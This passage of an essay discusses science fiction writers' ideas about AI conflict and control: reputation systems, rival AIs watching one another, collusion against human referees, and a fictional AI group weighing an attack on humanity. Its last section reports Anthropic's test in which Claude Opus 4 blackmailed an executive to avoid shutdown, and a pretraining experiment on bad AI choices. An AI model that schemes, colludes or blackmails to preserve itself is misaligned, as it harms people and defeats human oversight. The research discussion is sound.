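This scheme can work among AIs of similar strength, but it fails against one that no longer needs the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI's good standing is worth 100 to it and it could gain 20 by cheating. If it loses its standing whenever its peers catch it, cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. But if the AI is strong enough to seize the world's servers, for a gain of 1,000, even certain detection would leave it 900 ahead, so the threat to its reputation no longer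 deters it.

Deception is a problem even when the parties are equally strong. An AI that behaves well because it is waiting for its chance has the same record as an honest one. Hertling's system makes this worse because it gives the most power to the AIs with the best records, and so promotes a patient deceiver.

In the novels the system fails more simply, because the rogue AI cuts itself off from the global network and leaves its peers nothing to rate. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a result from evolutionary theory that cooperation based on reputation lasts only if the chance of knowing another party's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If help costs 1 and brings a benefit of 4, that chance must be above 25 per cent. For an AI in hiding it is close to zero, so the cooperation cannot last.

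Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation can govern today's AI agents. Governing by reputation requires, among other things, a lasting identity, consistent behaviour and an agent that cares about losing its good name. An operator can swap an agent's underlying model, instructions or memory, and any of these changes may alter its behaviour. New identities are also easy to create, so an agent with a bad record can return under another name. Reputation would work better on Hertling's AIs, because they are lasting characters who want to advance and the institute's licences make their identities harder to discard. Real regulators would have to create those conditions before a reputation system could work.

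Mindplex's *Measuring what truly matters* argues that people now applaud AI mainly for raw intelligence, and that a market in reputations could reward trustworthiness instead. Such a market may be useful among ordinary commercial agents, where no single betrayal is decisive. For larger stakes, Schneier (2025) argues in *AI and Trust* that laws and security technology scale better than morals and reputation. Hu and colleagues likewise prefer controls that limit what an agent can do in the first place. The institute's licences are one such control. A check on who owns large computers might have found the rogue AI that the ratings missed.

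*The Turing Exception* (2015) is about people overcorrecting. After the rogue AI nearly wins, the United States allows only weak AIs that obey human commands, and China does the same. About 80 per cent of the world economy had depended on AI, so the ban causes a collapse in which many people die. Then runaway nanotechnology destroys Miami, and governments limit AIs everywhere to Class II. AIs that were once thousands of times as intelligent as humans can remember the intelligence they have lost.

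Some of them join XOR, a secret group named after the logical operation "exclusive or" because its members believe Earth has room for humans or AIs but not both. According to Fourmilab, XOR keeps calculating the AIs' chances of survival with and without an attack on humanity. Each new restriction makes peace look worse, until an attack seems to offer the better chance of survival.

The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) think that something similar could happen under existing law. They argue that humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma where each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs some of the basic private-law rights that corporations have, such as the right to own property and make contracts, because an AI that can trade has something to lose in a war.

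In the table above, trade would raise the score for mutual restraint. If it rose from 3 to 5, a side that expected peace would no longer gain by attacking for a score of 4. But a side that expected an attack would still strike, since 1 is better than 0, so the rights help only if both sides trust them to last. The rights would also do little to restrain an AI that could win outright and take everything it might otherwise buy.

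The investor Brad Feld (2014), who appears as a minor character in *The Last Firewall*, compared Hertling's reputation system with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and said that both break down or become unpredictable. The next year Danaylov asked Hertling about a kill switch for the internet and whether AI or humanity was the greater danger. Danaylov's notes do not include the answers. Judging by the novels, a kill switch might have stopped Tsarev's virus, which spread through the network, but it would not have stopped an AI that had already disconnected itself.

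### What Bear, Naam and Hertling said together

In Seattle in November 2013, the three novelists discussed conflict between humans and AI, but the published quotations are mostly about who will build AI and whether anyone will be in control. According to the blog 33rd Square's summary of Danaylov's round table, Hertling called the singularity an inevitable result of technological progress and evolution. Bear agreed and said that "in a sense" it was already here, because so many people neither understand their world nor have any control over it. He also thought the idea attracted a lot of self-promotion. Naam was much more sceptical, for the reasons he gave in the dispute over speed.

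Hertling expected AI to spread to hobbyists. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran on about $2.5 million of hardware. He thought hobbyists would have as much computing power at home by the early 2020s. At the rate he used elsewhere, a hundredfold improvement every ten years, the same power would cost about $25,000 in 2021. He asked whether hobbyists would have "different motivations" from a company's. Naam replied that IBM had spent far more on Watson's staff than on its hardware.

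The disagreement matters for conflict because it determines whom a government would have to watch. If Naam is right, a few large organisations build the dangerous systems and regulators can find them, but if Hertling is right, a licensing body like his institute would have to supervise people's homes. Both were partly right, because hobbyists can now run capable AI models on their own computers, but large companies trained most of those models at great expense.

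Naam's one hopeful point was that talk of the singularity makes people think about it, "so it can change what's going to happen". This is close to Brin's idea of a self-preventing prophecy. The quotations don't show whether any of the three expected a war.

### Brin's rival powers

Danaylov's topic list for his 2012 interview with Brin does not mention AI, so this account of Brin's views on controlling it draws on his other work. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that surveillance would spread regardless of the law, and that citizens' best defence was the ability to watch the powerful in return. He calls the general principle reciprocal accountability, meaning that rivals keep one another honest because each gains by exposing the others. He discussed it as a key to safe AI in an April interview with Paul Thies (2023). That July, Brin (2023) named five areas where it already works,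 though imperfectly: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports.

In May 2024, Brin (2024) outlined in the magazine *Reason* how to extend it to machines. People would offer AIs incentives, such as electricity and memory space, to become separate individuals who can answer for what they do. Customers would demand identification from any AI that wanted their business, and then set the AIs against each other, much as people who cannot follow the other side's lawyer hire one who can. A text published by the Foresight Institute expresses hope for a "great diversity of mega minds" holding one another to account, and credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an earlier version of the idea.

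The main objection is that the AIs might collude. Brin in effect wants to put them in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. If two AIs are considering a plot against humans, each can keep quiet or inform on the other. The scores in the table apply again, with keeping quiet in place of holding back and informing in place of building weapons. Each AI does better by informing, so the plot fails.

But the conditions that could keep two countries out of an arms race could also help AIs keep a plot secret. If the AIs deal with each other repeatedly and can see who informed, they may learn to keep quiet. A larger reward for informing makes this less likely. If the reward rises from 4 to 10, keeping quiet is the better choice only if each round counts for at least 78 per cent as much as the one before, instead of 33 per cent. No reward is large enough, though, if the plot would bring the AIs more than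 humans could ever offer.

The AIs also have to be really different from one another. If three independent watchers each miss a plot 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one AI may all miss it for the same reason, which would leave the chance at 10 per cent. Brin accepts that the AIs must first be separate, and wrote in his July 2023 post that rivalry is not even possible among AIs under a single corporation's control. But in an undated blog post he also claimed that people could apply the old methods of accountability to AI "with almost trivial ease". That is too optimistic, given how easily an operator can copy, alter or replace an agent.

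The other objection is that AIs might outgrow their human referees. When a reader pointed out in 2023 that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin agreed "at all levels" and answered that this is what politics is for. His reply explains who should write the rules now, but not who could enforce them once the AIs are far more intelligent than the referees. Courts can cope with experts who know more than the judge because the state behind the judge is stronger than any expert.

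In January 2026, Brin (2026) gave a different answer: the AIs may choose to keep the system going themselves. He thinks they would notice the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe looks empty although it should have had room for many civilisations, and conclude that most civilisations slide into rule by a single power and stagnate. They would also know that open competition had produced them, so they might create many kinds of AI to check one another and prevent a monopoly.

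This argument relies heavily on one of many explanations for why we see no alien civilizations. Even an AI that accepted it might not act on it, because whoever dominates benefits immediately, while stagnation comes later and may mostly harm others. Human monopolists have often understood that competition is good for society and kept their monopolies anyway. Brin himself writes that continuing the experiment "would require guts".

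## What fiction can and cannot show about the future of AI

### Stories as warnings

Brin thinks the best science fiction writers try to prevent a future rather than predict one. He calls a story a *self-preventing prophecy* when it frightens enough people into stopping what it warns about. Danaylov's notes on the 2012 interview list the idea as "the greatest form of science fiction" and give George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the example. Brin is slightly more cautious in *Our Favorite Cliché*, where he calls it "arguably the most important type of literature".

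The rulers in Orwell's novel watch everyone through telescreens without being watched themselves. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, Brin points out that real cameras have become smaller, cheaper and more common than Orwell imagined, but have not produced his kind of state. He suggests that people who had the novel's warning in mind may have made sure that cameras could also be used to watch those in power. He wants rival AIs to watch one another for much the same reason.

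Brin concedes that the effect of such works "can never be proved". That the disaster didn't happen is weak evidence that a warning worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had a 20 per cent chance of becoming Orwell's Oceania without the novel's help, and a 10 per cent chance if the novel worked as a warning. The country's chance of staying free was then 90 per cent if the warning worked and 80 per cent if it didn't. If it stays free, someone who began 50 per cent confident that the warning worked should now be only 53 per cent confident.

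Better evidence would trace a decision back to a specific story. In a conversation with the novelist S. B. Divya that Caltech published, Brin says that retired generals now admit that *Dr. Strangelove*, *On the Beach* and *Fail-Safe* helped prevent nuclear war. He doesn't name the generals, and a memory from decades later may show only that a film made an impression. Minutes or diaries from the time would be more convincing, especially if they recorded a change of plan. Researchers would also have to count the warnings that failed, because Brin's examples are mostly of disasters that people avoided, at least in part, and such a list makes warnings look effective whether or not they are.

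Readers can also take the wrong warning from a book. Brin complains that critics read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an attack on technology and *Frankenstein* as an attack on science, when he thinks the moral of *Frankenstein* is closer to "don't be a lousy dad". A famous story about AI could similarly leave readers afraid of robots that hate people, but the program in *Avogadro Corp* is dangerous because of the goal its maker gave it, not because it hates anyone.

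### Stories as rehearsals

Schroeder writes fiction for organisations as well as for the public. He works in strategic foresight, the study of several possible futures so that a client can prepare for them. Danaylov opened a 2021 talk, posted on Singularity Weblog, with Schroeder's remark that foresight is "about minimizing surprise", not about predicting the future. In *We're living in a moment of creative possibility*, Danaylov (2020) says the Canadian army commissioned two short novels from Schroeder, *Crisis in Zefra* (2005) and *Crisis in Urlia* (2011), as tools for study and research.

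A story is useful for this work because its author has to fill in details that a planning paper can leave out. For example, a hypothetical paper might state that peacekeepers will rely on small drones. In a story, somebody has to fly the drone, and an officer has to decide what to do when the picture disappears over a crowd. An army reader can object to any of this. The author may have the technology wrong, but the exercise is still worthwhile if readers discover that nobody had decided who gives orders when the link fails. *Avogadro Corp* is useful in the same way, because readers can see and question the doubtful step in its plot, from choosing phrases to making plans.

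Divya compares writing speculative fiction to an experiment: the author forms a hypothesis and tests it through the narrative. But a laboratory result can contradict the hypothesis, whereas a novelist decides how the test comes out. A story can therefore expose a gap in a plan, but it can't show that the plan would work.

Schroeder treated the singularity as one scenario among many. In the quotation Danaylov chose from the 2012 interview, Schroeder calls it a lens and tells listeners to "Develop other lenses!" By 2020, according to Danaylov's notes, Schroeder thought AI was "a bit of a red herring", though the notes don't give his reasons. His advice makes sense for planners whatever they think of AI, because preparing for only one future would leave them badly prepared for others.

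### Stories about the present

Doctorow said in the 2012 interview that "science fiction is very good at predicting the present" (quoted in Danaylov, 2012, *Cory Doctorow on AI*). Earlier that year, in *A Vocabulary for Speaking about the Future*, Doctorow (2012) made fun of the praise that science fiction gets for its predictions, but admitted that many of its writers think they are predicting.

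Doctorow (2007) gave his fullest explanation earlier, in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people predict what they can by reasoning and fill the gaps with the present day. Film-makers do this too. The robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars* is conscious and can break into the Death Star's computers, but he has to whistle because he lacks a $15 sound card.

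Doctorow also cites Orwell, but reads him as writing about 1948. This is compatible with Brin's view, since a warning is more likely to move people who already recognise part of what it describes. But reading the novels this way lowers their value as forecasts. The ban on Nexus in Naam's fiction reflects the years after 11 September 2001, and Hertling's Avogadro reflects the Google of 2011. Both are good guides to what worried well-informed Americans at the time.

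### The singularity as a religious story

Doctorow's 2007 essay also confirms that "progressive apocalypse" was his own phrase. He describes one common feeling that the world has been getting worse since a lost paradise, which ends naturally in an apocalypse, and another that each generation improves on the last. He thinks progress must also end somewhere, if only because people run out of improvements to imagine, and that science fiction writers call that end the singularity. He compares it to "the rapture of the nerds", a joke he credits to the novelist Ken MacLeod. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the joke to a character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), who says "the Rapture for nerds".

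Doctorow had written stories about the singularity, sometimes with Stross. In an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he wrote that these stories have "the same relation to futurism as romance novels do to love".

An apotheosis is the raising of a human to a god, so Bear's phrase "secular apotheosis" suggests that believers in the singularity expect technology to do what religion once promised. The phrase appears in the title of Danaylov's episode page but not in the two quotations below it, and the notes don't show whether Bear meant it as criticism. One of those quotations, "science fiction is history in reverse", at least fits a writer who saw the singularity as a familiar kind of story.

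Scholars of religion have made a similar case. Geraci argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds comes from Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world. He adds that other approaches to AI are common in Japan.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick answered Doctorow in a comment under the 2007 essay. He had argued in a book that the singularity is "a metaphor drawn from science", specifically the rising curve of an exponential graph, and that everything beyond the curve is guesswork mixed with hope and dread. He also quoted Vinge's remark that it was "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a singularity was building just as the approaching millennium was stirring religious excitement.

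Broderick is right that a forecast isn't false just because it resembles religious prophecy. An astronomer's calculation that an asteroid will hit the Earth is no less reliable for resembling the Book of Revelation. But the resemblance is a reason to give less weight to other people's belief in a forecast, since many of them might believe in a coming transformation whatever the evidence. The parts of the forecast can also be judged separately. METR can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the history of religious prophecy doesn't count against that measurement. Nobody has comparable evidence that people will live forever as software, which is the part of the forecast that most resembles heaven.

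### Danaylov's turn to story

Danaylov came to the subject in about 2006 by reading Stross's novel *Accelerando* and Kurzweil's non-fiction book *The Singularity Is Near* one after the other. In Philosophy Portal's interview *The Technological Singularity as Story*, he calls them "basically the same exact book" and says that Kurzweil's graphs became real to him only when a story gave them characters. He says he was a "total singularity fan" for the next few years, and he credits Schroeder's remark about lenses with ending that.

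In April 2021, Danaylov began publishing a book in instalments on his website. Its foreword, Singularity Weblog's *ReWriting the Human Story* (2021), takes its epigraph from Doctorow, who says that predictions present the future as inevitable, while stories present it as "up for grabs". Danaylov argues there that humanity's old stories divide people and that it needs a new one. In *Part I*, Danaylov (2021) goes further, arguing that the future is determined, but by a story people have made up.

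That August, in *Chapter 11*, Danaylov (2021) applied the idea to AI, predicting that an AI's origins will shape how it treats humans. One from a military laboratory would see allies and enemies, and one from a company would see customers and products. An open-source AI might see parents or friends. He fears that an AI that learns to see itself as the summit of evolution will treat humans as humans treat animals. He concludes that "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity", which closely follows a line of Doctorow's that he had picked as a favourite in Singularity Weblog's *Cory Doctorow on Walkaway*.

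By July 2026, when the philosopher Cadell Last interviewed him, Danaylov was criticising Kurzweil directly. Kurzweil divides the history of the cosmos into six epochs, ending with the universe waking up. Danaylov (2026), in *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, calls this "creationism in scientific clothing" because it promises heaven and makes humans the chosen species. He raises a similar objection to the claim that technological progress is unstoppable. He cites his childhood in Bulgaria, when East and West had much the same technology but built very different societies with it.

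The Bulgarian example is a good argument against the idea that technology dictates politics, but it doesn't show that every outcome is possible. Both sides in the Cold War built nuclear weapons and then had to live with them, whatever they believed about history. Similarly, a new story might persuade governments to slow AI research or share its benefits, but it would not change how hard it is to find the next improvement. Danaylov's position has shifted from saying in 2021 that a story determined the future to saying in the 2026 interview that "nothing is deterministic", which is easier to defend.

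### A vivid plot and a small probability

Hertling made the most direct case for fiction on Danaylov's site in a guest post published three days after his first interview. *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* (Hertling, 2014) gives five reasons to read science fiction. Fiction teaches people who would avoid a lecture, just as *The Goal*, a business novel that has sold more than two million copies, teaches manufacturing. It gets readers used to asking "what if". It makes complex ideas easier to follow. Any one book may contain mistakes, but people who read many can see which ideas recur and which are outliers. Finally, people who know friendly robots such as Data from *Star Trek* are less likely to panic about AI.

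The last reason is a problem for Brin, whose prophecies work only if they alarm people. Fiction that makes readers comfortable with AI may leave them calm about a danger that should alarm them. The reasons about teaching are sound but limited, because readers can learn a false idea from a novel as pleasantly as a true one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has a more basic objection. He calls it the fallacy of "generalization from fictional evidence", a phrase he first used in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that a story can't be a serious forecast because it has no room for uncertainty. An analyst can assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and add details to make it convincing, and every added detail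 makes the whole less likely.

The plot of *Avogadro Corp* shows how quickly this happens. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if everything above it is true.

| Claim | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly takes resources from its owners | 50% | 50% |
| It began as an office tool | 10% | 5% |
| Its goal came from a manager protecting his project | 20% | 1% |
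| It works mainly by altering emails | 30% | 0.3% |
| It eventually arms itself | 10% | 0.03% |

The full plot has a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening, yet it may feel more likely than the bare claim in the first row, because the manager's motive explains the AI's goal and the emails explain its success. Someone who finds the plot absurd may just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss the claim in the first row too, although it would take nearly 1,700 different plots, each as unlikely as this one, to make up that claim's 50 per cent.

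Yudkowsky thinks a story does damage even when nobody believes it, because people treat it as a precedent. He caught himself doing this with Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Someone had cited one of its characters, Tunç Blumenthal, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character.

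He also warns that a story can set the terms of a debate. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* leaves out every other possible future. Danaylov's question about a "Giga War between Terrans and Cosmists" has the same fault, since it starts from de Garis's two invented camps.

The objection also weakens Hertling's advice to read widely. Reading many books helps if their authors make different mistakes, but all novelists need a plot, which can lead them to the same ones. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct without a fight. Such an extinction may be more likely than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch, so a reader could finish a hundred novels about AI without encountering it.

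Matches between fiction and fact are also easy to find in hindsight. In the Last interview, Danaylov marvels that *Accelerando* grew out of a story called "Lobsters" and that many people now call AI agents lobsters because of the program OpenClaw. He adds that many engineers have never read the story. The shared name is therefore more likely to be a coincidence.

Brin partly answers Yudkowsky's objection in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, where he says he is more interested in "exploring possibilities than likelihoods". The objection weakens a forecast much more than a warning or a rehearsal, because an army can learn from rehearsing a crisis that will never happen in quite that form. But nobody can prepare for every possibility, so once a novel has drawn attention to a danger, people still need evidence from outside the novel to decide how much money and effort the danger deserves.

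### When the machine reads the warning

Brin's theory assumes that the audience for a warning is human. But language models now learn from text that includes stories about AI, and some researchers suspect that the models pick up the behaviour those stories describe.

Doctorow had worried about a similar effect on people. In an interview with Kirkus Reviews, he said that stories in which neighbours turn on each other after a disaster lead people to expect it, and that this expectation becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

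The suspicion about AI became widely known through a test Anthropic ran on its own model. In the test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 was monitoring email at an invented company when it found that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests. Anthropic mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. Its researchers thought the model had most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction. The best remedy they found was further training on synthetic stories about an AI that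 behaves ethically.

Unlike a company's explanation of its own product, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test. The researchers trained several models from scratch, changing only the material about AI in the training text. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

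The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with material about sinister machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001*. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs faced serious choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

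| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios like the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The results support the suspicion, but the harmful effect is modest. A model that guesses between two options will choose badly half the time, so 51 per cent is close to chance. The extra documents about bad AIs made no difference in the new scenarios. The good examples had a far larger effect, and it carried over to those scenarios.

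Companies train models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of that training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still did better, choosing badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

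The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of novels, because the researchers' filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction, and their synthetic documents included textbook chapters and research papers alongside science fiction passages and film plots. Choosing between two written options is also very different from blackmail by an agent with access to email. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Larger models with more thorough safety training may respond differently.

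Even so, Danaylov's guess in 2021 that stories would shape how AI treats people now has some experimental support. But the experiment tested the effect of the text a model is given, not whether it matters if an army or a company built the model. A novel written as one of Brin's prophecies might also make its human readers more careful but make a model slightly worse, a complication Orwell never had to consider.

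Good examples were a better remedy than silence about the danger. The model trained on almost no text about AI chose badly more than three times as often as the one trained with good examples. Many of those examples showed an AI that considered the harmful action and then rejected it, so a novelist can still describe the temptation in full. Tice and colleagues did part of their work with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, which a group called Hyperstition had collected for training models.
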